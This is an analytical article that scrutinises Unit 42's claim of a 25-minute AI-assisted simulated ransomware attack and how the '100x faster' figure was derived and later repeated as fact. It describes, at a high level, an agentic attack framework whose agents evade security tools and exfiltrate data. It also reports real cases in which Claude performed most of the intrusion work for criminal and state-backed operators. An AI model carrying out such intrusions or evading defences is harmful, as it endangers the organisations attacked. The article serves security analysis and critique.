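# Unit 42's 25-minute simulated ransomware attack using AI

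## How fast ransomware attacks moved before the simulation, 2021 to 2024

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's computer systems, steal data from them, or do both, and then demand payment. In February 2025 Unit 42, the threat research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that its researchers had simulated such an attack using generative AI (software that produces text or code on request) and had reached the data theft stage in 25 minutes. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2025* gives this result alongside a median of about two days for the real incidents that Unit 42 had investigated. The significance of the 25-minute result depends largely on what Unit 42 timed in those incidents and how much attackers had already sped up without AI.

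### The stages of an attack

IBM, whose X-Force unit investigates break-ins for clients much as Unit 42 does, found that most ransomware attacks follow the same five stages. The attackers first gain initial access, for instance through a deceptive email, a stolen password or a flaw in internet-facing software. Next they establish a foothold, which lets them control the compromised machine from outside. They then explore the network, collect passwords and move between machines until they have administrator privileges over most of it. In the fourth stage, exfiltration, they gather data and copy it out. Finally, they release the ransomware itself, which encrypts files across the network, and leave a note with their demand. Security professionals call this sequence the attack chain.

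Some attacks don't include all five stages. In the extortion cases that Unit 42 handled in 2024, attackers encrypted systems in 92% and stole data in 60%, according to Palo Alto Networks. That year, 49.5% of victims restored their files from backup, up from 11% in 2022, but attackers who have also stolen data can still extort such victims.

Organisations call in Unit 42 when their own staff can't handle an incident. Its consultants work out from logs what the intruders did and when, help to remove them, and sometimes negotiate the ransom. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells detection products. The company also advises readers of its incident reports to keep a response team on retainer, "such as Unit 42".

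A security team that needs three days to notice an intruder cannot stop a theft that takes two. Unit 42 therefore also tracks dwell time, the number of days an attacker spends in a network before anyone there discovers it. Palo Alto Networks put dwell time at 26.5 days in 2021, 13 days in 2023 and 7 days in 2024. Defenders were getting quicker, but on these figures attackers had usually stolen the data before they were discovered.

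### What time to exfiltration measures

Time to exfiltration is the time from initial compromise to confirmed data theft. It excludes the attacker's earlier research and preparation, and any encryption that follows the theft. Unit 42 abbreviates the measure as MTTE, but has been inconsistent about whether the M stands for "mean" or "median".

The mean, the median and the fastest quarter can give very different figures for the same incidents. Suppose a firm investigates eight thefts that took 1, 4, 20, 44, 52 and 95 hours, 9 days and 30 days. The mean, the total divided by eight, is six days. The median, midway between the fourth and fifth fastest thefts, is 48 hours, or two days. The fastest quarter is the two quickest thefts, and firms quote its upper limit, here four hours. All three figures are correct. If the slowest theft had taken 60 days instead of 30, the mean would have risen to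 almost ten days, while the median and the figure for the fastest quarter would have stayed the same.

Unit 42's annual reports give medians, as does Palo Alto Networks' *Today's Attack Trends* (2024), the 28 February post that announced one of those reports. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Predicts the Year of Disruption and Other Top Threats* (2024), posted that November, gives the same figures of nine days and two days but calls them a "mean time to exfiltrate". Since the numbers are identical, "mean" is almost certainly an error. It could mislead readers, because a few very slow intrusions pull a mean upward, and anyone who took the word literally would suppose that the typical theft took well under two days.

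### Unit 42's figures

The median time from compromise to data exfiltration fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2023, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2024). In almost 45% of the 2023 cases, attackers took the data within a day. Palo Alto Networks again reported a median of about two days for 2024, but the fastest quarter of attacks took at most about five hours that year, down from 15 hours in 2021. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, a trade account of Unit 42's later data, gives the 2024 figure as 285 minutes. In 19% of the 2024 cases, attackers stole data less than an hour after compromise.

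At a press briefing on 5 December 2024, Palo Alto Networks gave one day as the 2024 time for compromise and exfiltration, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Palo Alto warns against AI attacks, deepfakes, supply chain threats in 2025* (2024). This conflicts with the two-day figure from February 2025, which is the better number because it comes with a description of the cases behind it.

Those cases are incidents that clients hired Unit 42 to work on, so they are not a representative sample of attacks in general. The 2024 data covers just over 500 incidents from October 2023 to December 2024, about 80% of them at organisations based in the United States. Palo Alto Networks had acknowledged a year earlier that the incidents it never hears of "might be a large set". Its clients had also shifted over the years toward larger organisations with better security, so the 2021 and 2024 timings come from different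 kinds of victims.

The two-day median covers email fraud, espionage and insider theft as well as ransomware. Unit 42 had expected extortionists to steal data fastest, but cases without extortion were faster, with a median of under one day in 2022 and 2023. Because the median for all cases must lie between the medians for cases with and without extortion, the median for extortion cases in 2023 must have been at least two days.

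Earlier detection may also explain part of the fall in median exfiltration time, though nobody has measured how much. A theft that defenders interrupt has no exfiltration time. If defenders are catching intruders sooner, as the dwell times suggest, they catch the slow ones, and the median for the remaining thefts falls even if no attacker works faster. Palo Alto Networks described the same effect with encryption, saying some cases no longer counted as ransomware because clients had called before the attackers encrypted anything.

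### Faster attacks before generative AI

The timing suggests that AI did not cause the fall. ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to a wide public, came out at the end of November 2022. The median had stopped falling by 2023 and stayed flat through 2024, even though criminals had better models and more practice with them by then.

Unit 42 did not credit AI at the time either. Palo Alto Networks wrote in 2024 that attackers were experimenting with AI but had not found "threat-market fit", and that a large effect was "still a year or two out". It had seen attackers use AI to forge faces and voices, write more convincing deceptive emails, research targets and help write code. Most of these uses come before initial access, so they may let an attacker into more networks but cannot shorten an interval that begins once the attacker is in. Help with code could shorten it, but Unit 42 had found only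 rudimentary results there.

A year later, Palo Alto Networks gave a different explanation, attributing the acceleration to automation, ransomware-as-a-service (in which developers lease ready-made ransomware to other criminals) and generative AI. It repeated the list in *Five Security Concerns for CISOs and How to Address Them* (2025), an e-book for security executives. Readers can't tell from either publication how much each factor contributed.

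The 2024 report gives simpler explanations. Thieves increasingly copied everything within reach and sorted it afterwards, which saved them the time of looking for valuable files. In 2023 a group called CL0P exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, against so many organisations that Palo Alto Networks inferred the group had automated the theft as well as the break-in. The theft was comparatively easy to automate because the data sat on the server that the flaw exposed, so the attackers had no network to explore. Ordinary scripts are enough for that, and a batch of such cases will lower the median time.

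Better evidence predates ChatGPT. IBM found that the average time from initial access to the release of ransomware fell from 1,600 hours, or over two months, in 2019 to 9.5 days in 2020 and 3.85 days in 2021, a 94% drop in two years. The study was published on 1 June 2022 and covered more than 150 ransomware cases (VentureBeat, 2022). IBM (2023) reported a similar drop, from two months to under four days, when it announced its annual threat report in February 2023.

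The main change was in how the criminals organised their business. In all the attacks that IBM studied, criminals known as initial access brokers had broken in and sold the access to a ransomware crew. In 2019 a broker's malware might sit in a network for weeks before anyone used it. The crew then took 26 days on average, well under half of the attack's total length. By 2021 brokers were passing access on much sooner. The crews had also become quicker at gaining administrator privileges, helped for a time by a newly published flaw in Windows. IBM found no substantial change in the crews' tools and techniques. Only one victim had adopted any of the five basic controls that IBM considered effective against such attacks.

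The study has limits as a precedent. IBM reported averages, and the longest attack in 2019 lasted nearly eight months, so part of the drop may reflect the absence of a few very slow cases in later years. IBM measured the time to encryption but could not draw a firm conclusion about how long data theft took, because many of its investigations lacked evidence. The two firms' figures for 2021 are also inconsistent. IBM found that attackers deployed ransomware in less than four days, while Unit 42 found that they took nine days to steal data, although theft normally comes first. The firms' different clients and statistics probably explain this. Times still fell steeply within each firm's own cases, and in IBM's they fell before criminals had much access to generative AI.

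Individual attacks had by then become very fast. *Quantum Ransomware* (2022), by The DFIR Report, a group of analysts who publish detailed accounts of intrusions, describes an attack that took 3 hours and 44 minutes from initial access to ransomware across the whole network. Only automated malware was active for roughly the first two hours, and human operators did the rest in less than two more. The figure measures time to ransom, not time to exfiltration, because the analysts saw no clear sign of the data theft that the attackers claimed in their note. The attack was among the fastest the group had seen. SecurityWeek compared it with an October 2020 attack in which encryption began after 29 hours, and with the security firm Mandiant's worldwide median dwell time of roughly five days for ransomware intruders.

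The fast cases in Unit 42's own 2025 report are similar. One group entered a municipal government's network through a remote-access service that did not require two-factor authentication, and stole 500 gigabytes of data within seven hours. Another, Muddled Libra, persuaded a service provider's helpdesk to grant it access and took 40 minutes to reach an account with control over the network. Palo Alto Networks does not mention AI in either case. AI may still have been used, but the missing login check and the persuasive caller are enough to explain what happened.

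In the fastest quarter of attacks, the time between break-in and theft fell from 15 hours in 2021 to five in 2024. Without figures for the years between, it is unclear when the drop happened, and some of it may have come in 2024. Even so, no published case from these years shows AI shortening that time.

### The forecast of November 2024

On 21 November 2024, Unit 42 published its predictions for 2025. Palo Alto Networks wrote that generative AI would reduce the time attackers needed at every stage, and that the time to exfiltration would fall "as low as 25 minutes for some incidents". The company described this as "over 100x faster attacks in just three years".

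The multiple is roughly right only when measured from the 2023 figure of two days, since 2,880 minutes divided by 25 is about 115. Measured from the 2021 figure of nine days, it would be more than 500. Neither year is three years before 2025. A more serious problem is that the calculation divides a median time by an extreme one, which makes the change look dramatic. Nearly a fifth of the thefts that Unit 42 investigated in 2024 took less than an hour, and some of those may already have taken 25 minutes or less, so 25 minutes was a rather modest prediction for "some incidents".

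The post does not explain how its 25-minute forecast was derived. Three months later, on 25 February 2025, Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (2025), the announcement of that year's report, gave the same figure as the result of a "controlled experiment". Two of the six people credited with the forecast, Michael Sikorski and Jamie Williams, also contributed to the report, so the two figures plausibly have the same origin. But the forecast mentions no experiment and the report gives no date for one, so it is unknown whether Unit 42 had already run it in November.

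## What Unit 42 reported in February and May 2025

The *Global Incident Response Report 2025* describes Unit 42's experiment in three short paragraphs and a small chart, in a chapter on AI-assisted attacks. Palo Alto Networks argued there that attackers with AI can do in minutes what used to take days or weeks. To test this, Unit 42's researchers simulated a ransomware attack, using generative AI at each stage. The simulated attack took 25 minutes, which the company compared with the two-day median for real incidents and called "about 100 times faster".

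The report gives no other details about how the test worked. Its page on data and methodology covers the incident cases and Unit 42's threat research, but not the simulation. Palo Alto Networks described the results as "lab-based", so it was not claiming that criminals had already done the same.

The chart's two-day figure for an attack without AI is the median from real investigations, according to the text above the chart. A reader who saw only the chart could conclude that Unit 42 ran its simulation twice, once without AI, because the bars for attacks with and without AI appear above a caption about speed differences "in a simulated attack, before and after using AI-assisted techniques".

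Palo Alto Networks called the test a "controlled experiment" when it announced the report, which could lead readers to make the same mistake. In science, a controlled experiment usually compares two groups or trials that differ in only one respect. Unit 42 published a result for the attack with AI but none for the same attack without it. The company may have meant only that the test took place in a controlled setting.

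### What the 25 minutes include

Unit 42 measured the 25 minutes from initial compromise to data exfiltration. It also used AI before the compromise, but the figure excludes any time spent studying the target or preparing a way in. Unit 42 times real incidents the same way, so the comparison with them is fair in this respect.

The 25 minutes also excludes encryption, whose duration depends on the ransomware and the files. In tests described in Splunk's *Gone in 52 Seconds…and 42 Minutes*, the fastest sample encrypted its files in just over four minutes, while the slowest took more than three and a half hours. Adding these times to Unit 42's result gives a total of about half an hour to four hours. Stopping the timing at the theft is reasonable because an attacker can demand money for stolen data alone, but the result is not comparable with times to ransom such as the 3 hours and 44 minutes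 that The DFIR Report recorded in 2022.

### How much the AI did on its own

In February, Palo Alto Networks called the simulated attack AI-assisted, and its passage on the experiment did not mention agents. The company first connected the experiment with agentic AI on 14 May, in *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025). Agentic AI plans a task, acts through software tools, checks the result and tries again with little human direction. The company wrote that Unit 42 had used AI "at every stage of the attack chain" and that the gain in speed was "powered entirely by AI". It also credited agentic AI with compressing the attack "into a single lunch break".

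In its August e-book for security executives, Palo Alto Networks went back to calling the simulated attacks AI-assisted, and Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* uses the same term.

Each of these descriptions could fit very different experiments. A researcher using AI at every stage might ask a chatbot for a deceptive email, then a script, then help with an error message, and carry out every step by hand, or might start a program and watch it work through the attack alone. Unit 42's use of "AI-assisted" doesn't rule out a high degree of autonomy either. Its *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a later, real intrusion in which a criminal used AI to breach a company's network "autonomously".

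"Powered entirely by AI" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people did none of the work, or that AI accounts for the whole difference between two days and 25 minutes. The first reading fits poorly with the post's claim elsewhere that the framework can carry out attacks with "minimal input from the attacker", which implies some human input. Supporting the second reading would require a comparison with the same attack carried out without AI.

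It is unclear whether the framework produced the 25-minute result. In May, Palo Alto Networks wrote that "this kind of automation" had made the simulation possible, which connects the two only loosely. Unit 42 was still developing the framework then, and the experiment was at least eleven weeks old. The researchers may have used an early version of the framework or built it afterwards.

### The Agentic AI Attack Framework

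The framework is a set of AI agents, each specialised in one part of an attack. The May post covers seven:

- The reconnaissance agent gathers information about an organisation and looks for weak points.
- The initial access agent gets the attacker into a first system, either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw.
- The execution agent runs the attacker's code on that system.
- The persistence agent preserves the attacker's access when defenders remove part of it.
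- The defense evasion agent keeps security tools from recognising the attack.
- The discovery agent maps the internal network and finds the data worth stealing.
- The exfiltration agent copies that data out.

All seven agents work in the same loop. Each takes an action, checks the result and, if the action failed, writes itself a new instruction and tries another approach. For example, when an employee ignores a deceptive message, the initial access agent rewrites it and sends it through a different channel. An ordinary script stops when it encounters something its author did not foresee, and a person has to work out what went wrong. If an agent can do this itself, the attack loses less time at each obstacle. The total time saved depends on the number of obstacles, which Unit 42 did not report.

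The appendix to Palo Alto Networks' February report sorts the techniques of real attackers into twelve categories, and six of these have no counterpart among the seven agents. The six include stealing passwords, gaining higher privileges, moving from one machine to another, and the final damage, which includes encryption. These are important steps. In IBM's ransomware cases, for example, quicker access to administrator privileges had helped to shorten the attacks. Palo Alto Networks said it was describing only "key tactics", so the framework may have more agents than the post covers, or the discovery agent may do some of this work.

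The post mixes three kinds of material, and its only test result is a single sentence on the 25-minute simulation, which Palo Alto Networks repeats in the entry on exfiltration. The company gives no time for any individual stage and no result for any individual agent.

The second kind is illustration. Each agent comes with a short story about an unnamed organisation, such as one in which a finance chief ignores an email. The stories are in the present tense, which makes them read like observations, but they give no dates or measurements. Some could not have happened within the 25 minutes. In one, the execution agent waits for a moment when it will not attract attention. In another, the persistence agent has been in place for days when a security scan removes part of its access, which the agent then restores. These behaviours would make an attack harder to stop but would not help an attacker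 finish within half an hour.

The rest is Palo Alto Networks' prediction that attackers would build specialised agents, chain them together and, "in the near future", run whole campaigns with little human direction. This was reasonable to expect. SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42* reports that by April 2026 Unit 42 had a proof of concept in which AI agents chained several stages of an attack on cloud systems. But that was a different system, so it can't show how the 2025 simulation worked.

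By May 2025, Unit 42 had seen real attackers use AI in more modest ways. The company listed four: faking the voices and faces of employees in calls to helpdesks, faking identities in job interviews, negotiating ransoms, and searching a victim's systems for passwords with the help of an AI assistant. None of the four involved an AI agent running an attack. Only the password search clearly falls between initial access and data theft, so only it would be likely to shorten the time to exfiltration.

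### What Unit 42 left out

To judge the experiment, a reader needs to know what Unit 42 attacked, what tools it used, how many times it tried and how much its researchers helped. The table shows what the company published about each of these in its reports, posts and e-book.

| Detail | What Unit 42 published |
|---|---|
| Start and end of the timing | Initial compromise to data exfiltration |
| AI models and tools | "GenAI" in February, "agentic AI" in May; no model names |
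| Target network and amount of data | Nothing |
| Defences on the network | Nothing |
| Human input | "Minimal input" for the framework; nothing about the timed attack |
| Number of runs | No number; "a ransomware attack" in February, "internal simulations" in August |
| Failed or abandoned runs | Nothing |
| Matched run without AI | None; the comparison is with real incidents |

The significance of the 25-minute time probably depends most on the target network. The speed would be impressive if Unit 42's researchers had to cross a large network with working security software and defenders on duty, but unremarkable if the data sat on the first server they broke into, as in the MOVEit thefts. Palo Alto Networks has published nothing that favours either possibility.

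The meaning of the 25-minute figure depends on how many simulations Unit 42 ran. If there was only one, a second might have taken 20 minutes or five hours. If there were several, as the plural "simulations" in the August e-book suggests, 25 minutes could be the average or the fastest time. For example, if Unit 42 had run ten simulations, of which five failed, four took between one and three hours and one took 25 minutes, it would be accurate but misleading to say that "AI-assisted attacks could reduce the time to exfiltration to just 25 minutes".

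Unit 42 did not name the models it used, so it is hard to tell which generation of AI the result reflects. The models must have been available by February 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Readers would need to know which models Unit 42 used to estimate how much faster the same attack would be with newer ones.

Unit 42 had good reason to withhold its prompts and attack tools, because criminals could use them. That reason does not apply to the number of runs, the number of failures, the rough size of the network or whether anyone was defending it, because those facts would be of little use to an attacker.

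Palo Alto Networks filed the May post under "products and services" on its blog, and the post was not written as a research paper either. Its links lead to a product announcement, a page for obtaining the February report, Unit 42's exercises for clients, an article on North Korean job applicants and a page about Unit 42. None leads to a technical description of the framework or data from the simulation.

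### The hundredfold comparison

As in the November forecast, "100x" comes from dividing two days (2,880 minutes) by 25 minutes, which gives about 115. The company gave its median only as "about two days". If the exact figure was between one and a half and two and a half days, the ratio is between 86 and 144, so "about 100" is a fair rounding.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. The table adds two more baselines, 285 minutes and one hour. According to SecureWorld, data theft took no more than 285 minutes in the fastest quarter of 2024 cases. It took less than an hour in nearly a fifth of that year's cases.

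| Baseline | Minutes | Divided by 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Median theft, 2024 | about 2,880 | about 115 |
| Upper limit of the fastest quarter, 2024 | 285 | about 11 |
| A theft that takes one hour | 60 | 2.4 |

None of these ratios measures the effect of AI, because the simulation differed from the real incidents in more than its use of AI. It took place in a laboratory, against a target that Unit 42 had chosen, and the people running it wanted to finish. To isolate the effect of AI, Unit 42 would have had to give the same task on the same network to an equally skilled team without AI. If T is the time in minutes that this team would have needed, the hundredfold gain splits into two parts:

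115 ≈ (2,880 ÷ T) × (T ÷ 25)

The first part is the difference between a real intrusion and a laboratory exercise, and the second is the gain from AI. Unit 42 has not published T, so the two cannot be separated.

Some evidence suggests that skilled people can be quick without much help. The security training organisation SANS surveyed ethical hackers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems. According to Computer Weekly, more than 40% said they needed two hours or less to collect and exfiltrate data after gaining access. If T were two hours, AI would have made the attack 4.8 times faster, and the remaining factor of 24 would come from the laboratory. This is only an illustration, because the hackers were answering a survey and the networks they had in mind may have been harder or easier to attack than Unit 42's.

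In 2024 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that hackers had stolen data from a decoy network in 15 minutes, even less than the 25 in Unit 42's test. The decoy was aimed at Chinese state attackers, according to ThreatLocker's *Silent Heists*, an article in a security vendor's magazine. In the quoted remark, Wray doesn't mention AI. Dividing two days by 15 minutes, as Unit 42 did with 25, would make these hackers 192 times faster than the median intruder. That ratio wouldn't be a good measure of their tools, because a decoy is built to attract thieves and is easier to rob than most companies. A test network may be easier to rob too.

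Real intrusions are slow partly because intruders spend much of the time sleeping, attending to other victims, or pausing because a security tool has blocked them or they want to avoid notice. Many also break in only to sell the access to somebody else, a hand-off that a team carrying out every stage itself doesn't need. FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report*, a secondary account of investigations by the security firm Mandiant, puts the median time from initial access to this hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022, about 19 times as long as the whole simulation. It gives a more recent median of 22 seconds, so criminals can save hours just by organising the sale differently.

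AI might still remove some of this idle time. Palo Alto Networks pointed out that agents do not get tired and that one attacker could run many of them at once. A laboratory comparison between two teams would miss that benefit because neither team would stop for the night, but the simulation did not measure it either. Only evidence from real attacks that used AI can show whether it shortens the waiting in them.

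### Unit 42's caveats and its exercises for clients

Palo Alto Networks was more cautious about AI than its 25-minute figure might suggest. In February, it called the malicious use of generative AI "more evolutionary than revolutionary at this point", though it said AI was already transforming what attackers could do. In May, it wrote that AI still "serves as an amplifier for traditional attack techniques" and that the basic strategies for detecting and responding to attacks still worked. On this view, AI helps attackers do familiar things faster, and the challenge for defenders is responding in time. The February report therefore recommends automated responses that contain an intruder before any data leaves the network.

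Unit 42 also planned to build the framework's capabilities into its purple team exercises, in which a "red team" attacks a client's systems while working openly with the "blue team" that defends them. Palo Alto Networks expected to fit more simulations into the same time because the AI-driven attacks are fast.

Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 AI Threat Readiness* (2025) describes a service of this kind, which the company was selling by November 2025. Human experts play the attackers and use AI to write deceptive messages, generate malware and speed up data theft, while the client's security staff follow the logs and alerts. The description does not mention the May framework. Clients can see most of what is missing from the published account of the simulation, because the network and defences are their own and they can watch the attackers.

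## How the figure was used and disputed, May 2025 to January 2026

Two weeks after Palo Alto Networks published its post on the attack framework, one of its executives presented the 25-minute figure to Congress. The company repeated the number in more testimony, blog posts and a white paper. It gradually shifted from describing a laboratory result to making a statement about real attacks, but cited no new measurement.

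### From a laboratory result to a claim about real attacks

Wendi Whitmore, the company's chief security intelligence officer, submitted written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security for a hearing on 28 May 2025. In *Innovation Nation*, Whitmore (2025) attributed the 25 minutes to "a controlled experiment" and wrote only that AI-assisted attacks "could" be this fast. Whitmore listed real incidents separately. In the fastest quarter of the 2024 cases, attackers stole data in under five hours, three times faster than in 2021. Whitmore expected agentic AI to run multi-step attacks by itself only "in the future".

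A careful reader of Whitmore's testimony would have learned that real attacks had sped up about threefold and that the hundredfold gain came from a test. But Whitmore left out the two-day median on which that gain depends. The only times given for data theft are five hours and one hour, and neither is close to a hundred times as long as 25 minutes.

By September the company no longer distinguished the test from real incidents. De Angelo (2025) wrote in *The Ransomware Speed Crisis*, a post on the company's blog, that some attacks finish, data theft included, "in as little as 25 minutes". De Angelo supported this statement of fact with a link to the company's November 2024 forecast, which had predicted such speeds for 2025. A few lines later De Angelo linked to the same forecast for what "experts predict" might happen by 2025.

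Whitmore testified again on 10 December, to the House Committee on Financial Services. In *From Principles to Policy*, Whitmore (2025) attributed the 25-minute figure to company research and linked to the May post. In the paragraph before, Whitmore wrote that attackers' time from compromise to exfiltration was "now 100x faster than four years ago", applying to real attacks a hundredfold gain that in May had referred to the experiment.

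Whitmore also wrote that the 25 minutes included "reconnaissance, compromise, and data exfiltration", whereas in the May post Palo Alto Networks had measured them from initial compromise. Most readers would conclude that the simulation covered more than it did, because reconnaissance usually means studying a target before attacking it, and Whitmore listed it first. Whitmore may instead have meant exploring the network after getting in, which attackers also do.

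On 5 January 2026, Palo Alto Networks published a white paper named after the figure, *The 25-Minute Ransomware Attack*. The paper's web page states that attacks "now complete in as little as 25 minutes" and gives the increase in speed as more than a hundredfold within three years. Its description of the paper mentions neither a simulation nor AI. The November 2024 forecast, by then more than a year old, used the same three-year period.

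Five weeks later the company promoted the white paper in a blog post, Palo Alto Networks' *Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Under the words "Unit 42 data", the post lists nine days for 2021, two days for 2023 and, for 2024, "Fastest attacks completed in 25 minutes". The figure had earlier been a forecast about 2025, but the post presents it as a measurement from 2024. The post also opens with an imagined incident in which the attacker starts encrypting files 25 minutes before anyone notices, which is a different interval from the time taken to complete an attack.

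De Angelo's links suggest that marketing staff copied the number from earlier marketing and lost track of its origin. None of this shows that anyone set out to mislead. The claim may be true, given how fast some real thefts in 2024 were, but none of these publications identifies a real attack that took 25 minutes.

### Checking the December claim

The comparison is with 2021, four years before December 2025. Unit 42 had published two figures for that year, the median and the upper limit of the fastest quarter. The table compares each with the same figure for 2024, and also compares the 2021 median with the simulation.

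| Comparison | 2021 | Later figure | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of real incidents | 9 days | about 2 days | 4.5 |
| Fastest quarter of real incidents | 15 hours | about 5 hours | 3 |
| Median of real incidents, then the simulation | 9 days | 25 minutes | 518 |

None of the three gives a factor of 100. For the typical theft to be a hundred times faster than in 2021, the median would have to be about 2 hours and 10 minutes. That is impossible on the 2024 data, because the upper limit of the fastest quarter was longer than that, and the median cannot be shorter than this limit. For the fastest quarter to be a hundred times faster, its upper limit would have to be nine minutes.

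Whitmore could have had newer data in December, but the testimony cites none and repeats the May figure that one theft in five took less than an hour. The "100x" more likely comes from the earlier calculation, which divided the two-day median by the simulation's 25 minutes. Neither number dates from four years earlier, and only the median describes real attacks. The company's published data would have supported a claim that thefts had become three to five times faster since 2021.

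### The company's commercial interest

Palo Alto Networks sells products to defend against the kind of attack it described. De Angelo ends by recommending two of them, Cortex XDR and Cortex XSIAM, which detect attacks and respond automatically. The white paper's web page warns security teams that rely on traditional protection that they are "already behind". In the February post, the company asks whether the reader's current products could stop a 25-minute attack and offers Cortex XDR as the answer.

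The testimony had a similar aim. Whitmore's first recommendation in December was that financial supervisors recognise AI-driven platforms for security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation for attacks, as a "best practice". Whitmore described a customer whose average response time fell from 24 hours to 14 minutes after it bought such a platform. This argument relies heavily on the attacker's speed. A team that responds in 24 hours can still interrupt a two-day theft, but only a team that responds about as fast as that customer has a chance of interrupting a 25-minute one.

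A warning can be accurate even if whoever issues it has a commercial interest. The company's 2024 data came from more than 500 incidents in 38 countries, and few organisations outside government see as many. Whitmore also noted that the company had contributed to the first US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against critical infrastructure. Most firms that investigate break-ins have a commercial interest, but they usually notice changes in criminal behaviour before academics do.

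The warning was also useful. If one theft in five takes less than an hour, an organisation that needs a day to respond has a serious problem, whether or not the thieves use AI. The one-in-five figure comes from real incidents and supports faster, more automated defence even without the simulation. The company weakened a good argument by presenting a laboratory result as a fact about criminals.

### What AI could do in attacks in 2025

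Other organisations debated the same question that year, with evidence of very uneven quality. On 7 May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with access to classified intelligence and no product to sell, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The agency judged it almost certain that AI would continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. It also warned that technical surprise was likely.

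The NCSC expected AI to matter most in finding and exploiting software flaws. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the agency thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further, a change that time to exfiltration would not measure.

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University tested how much of a ransomware attack a language model could run without human help. Their program has a model write the malicious code during the attack, check whether the code worked and correct it if not. They tried it with two openly available models on three simulated machines: a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each machine held ordinary files and ten sensitive ones, and the team prepared ten sets of files per machine.

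On average, the models found between six and seven of the ten sensitive files. Code to steal files worked in 65% of runs, and code to encrypt them worked in 85%. The larger model often refused to read out the contents of private files, so its success rate for that task on the company server was 10%. A complete run cost about $0.70 at commercial prices.

In one recorded run on the company server, the program began encrypting files after about 75 seconds. It was that fast partly because it started on the machine that held the files. Raz and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken in, and they left out gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and evading security software. Those stages take up much of the time in a real intrusion. The experiment is good evidence that a model can make the decisions on a single computer, but little evidence of how fast it would cross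 a company's network.

The researchers also named the models, described the machines, and reported the number of runs and the failure rates. Raz told CyberScoop, in *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, that they had withheld scripts and prompts, among other material, because attackers could use them. Unit 42 could have published the same details about its own test while withholding the same kinds of material.

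The program became famous by accident after the team uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, during final testing. Analysts at the security company ESET found it there in August 2025. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but said it was probably a proof of concept and that nobody had seen it in a real attack. The company added an update about its origin on 3 September, after hearing from the researchers, but kept the description. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* explains that the program does not work outside a laboratory, though Raz thought that real attackers were probably developing similar tools.

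### Anthropic's espionage case

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used its AI model, Claude, in a real campaign of theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal used Claude to help collect passwords and break into networks, and to select which data to steal, but people still directed the operation closely.

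Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the company's next case, in which a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

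Anthropic gave example timings for two parts of the operation. Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, and two to six hours taking data from a database and sorting it. The operators needed at most half an hour in total for both parts. Even the shortest time for the database work is almost five times as long as Unit 42's whole simulation. However, some of the sorting came after the theft, and spies have less reason to hurry than extortionists. The group mainly saved labour, which let it attack many organisations at once, and a measure of time per theft would miss most of that benefit.

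Several security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces defenders could use to check their own systems. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", the technology news site The Stack reported. Experts interviewed for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, including some at Anthropic, stressed that such attacks still depended on skilled people.

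The missing indicators are a weakness, because without them outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for what happened, but their absence is poor grounds for concluding that the campaign was invented. Anthropic holds the best evidence, the record of what the attackers asked Claude to do, and had informed the authorities and affected organisations. It also published details that make its product look worse. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

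Anthropic did overstate Claude's speed in its announcement of 13 November, claiming thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a far lower rate, and noted the change at the foot of the page.

### The withdrawn MIT paper

A working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and executives at Safe Security attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware events to attackers using AI. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after widespread criticism from experts, including Beaumont and the malware researcher Marcus Hutchins.

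In *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, Gooding reported the main objection, that the paper relabelled traditional ransomware operations as AI-enabled without evidence. Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups concerned, said the paper counted almost every major one as an AI user. It included Emotet, a malware network that authorities had taken down in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. Safe Security, like Palo Alto Networks, sells AI-based products for managing this kind of risk.

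The withdrawal shows how easily a precise number about AI and ransomware could circulate with almost no evidence to support it. Unit 42's figure at least came from an experiment. The Anthropic and New York University results rest on separate evidence, so the withdrawal does not count against them.

### Criticism of "machine speed"

The 25-minute claim seems to have drawn no direct published criticism. The closest was MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay by Hutchins, who had stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017. The essay doesn't mention Unit 42's simulation, but it disputes the claim that AI now lets attackers move at "machine speed", a phrase De Angelo had used in promoting the figure.

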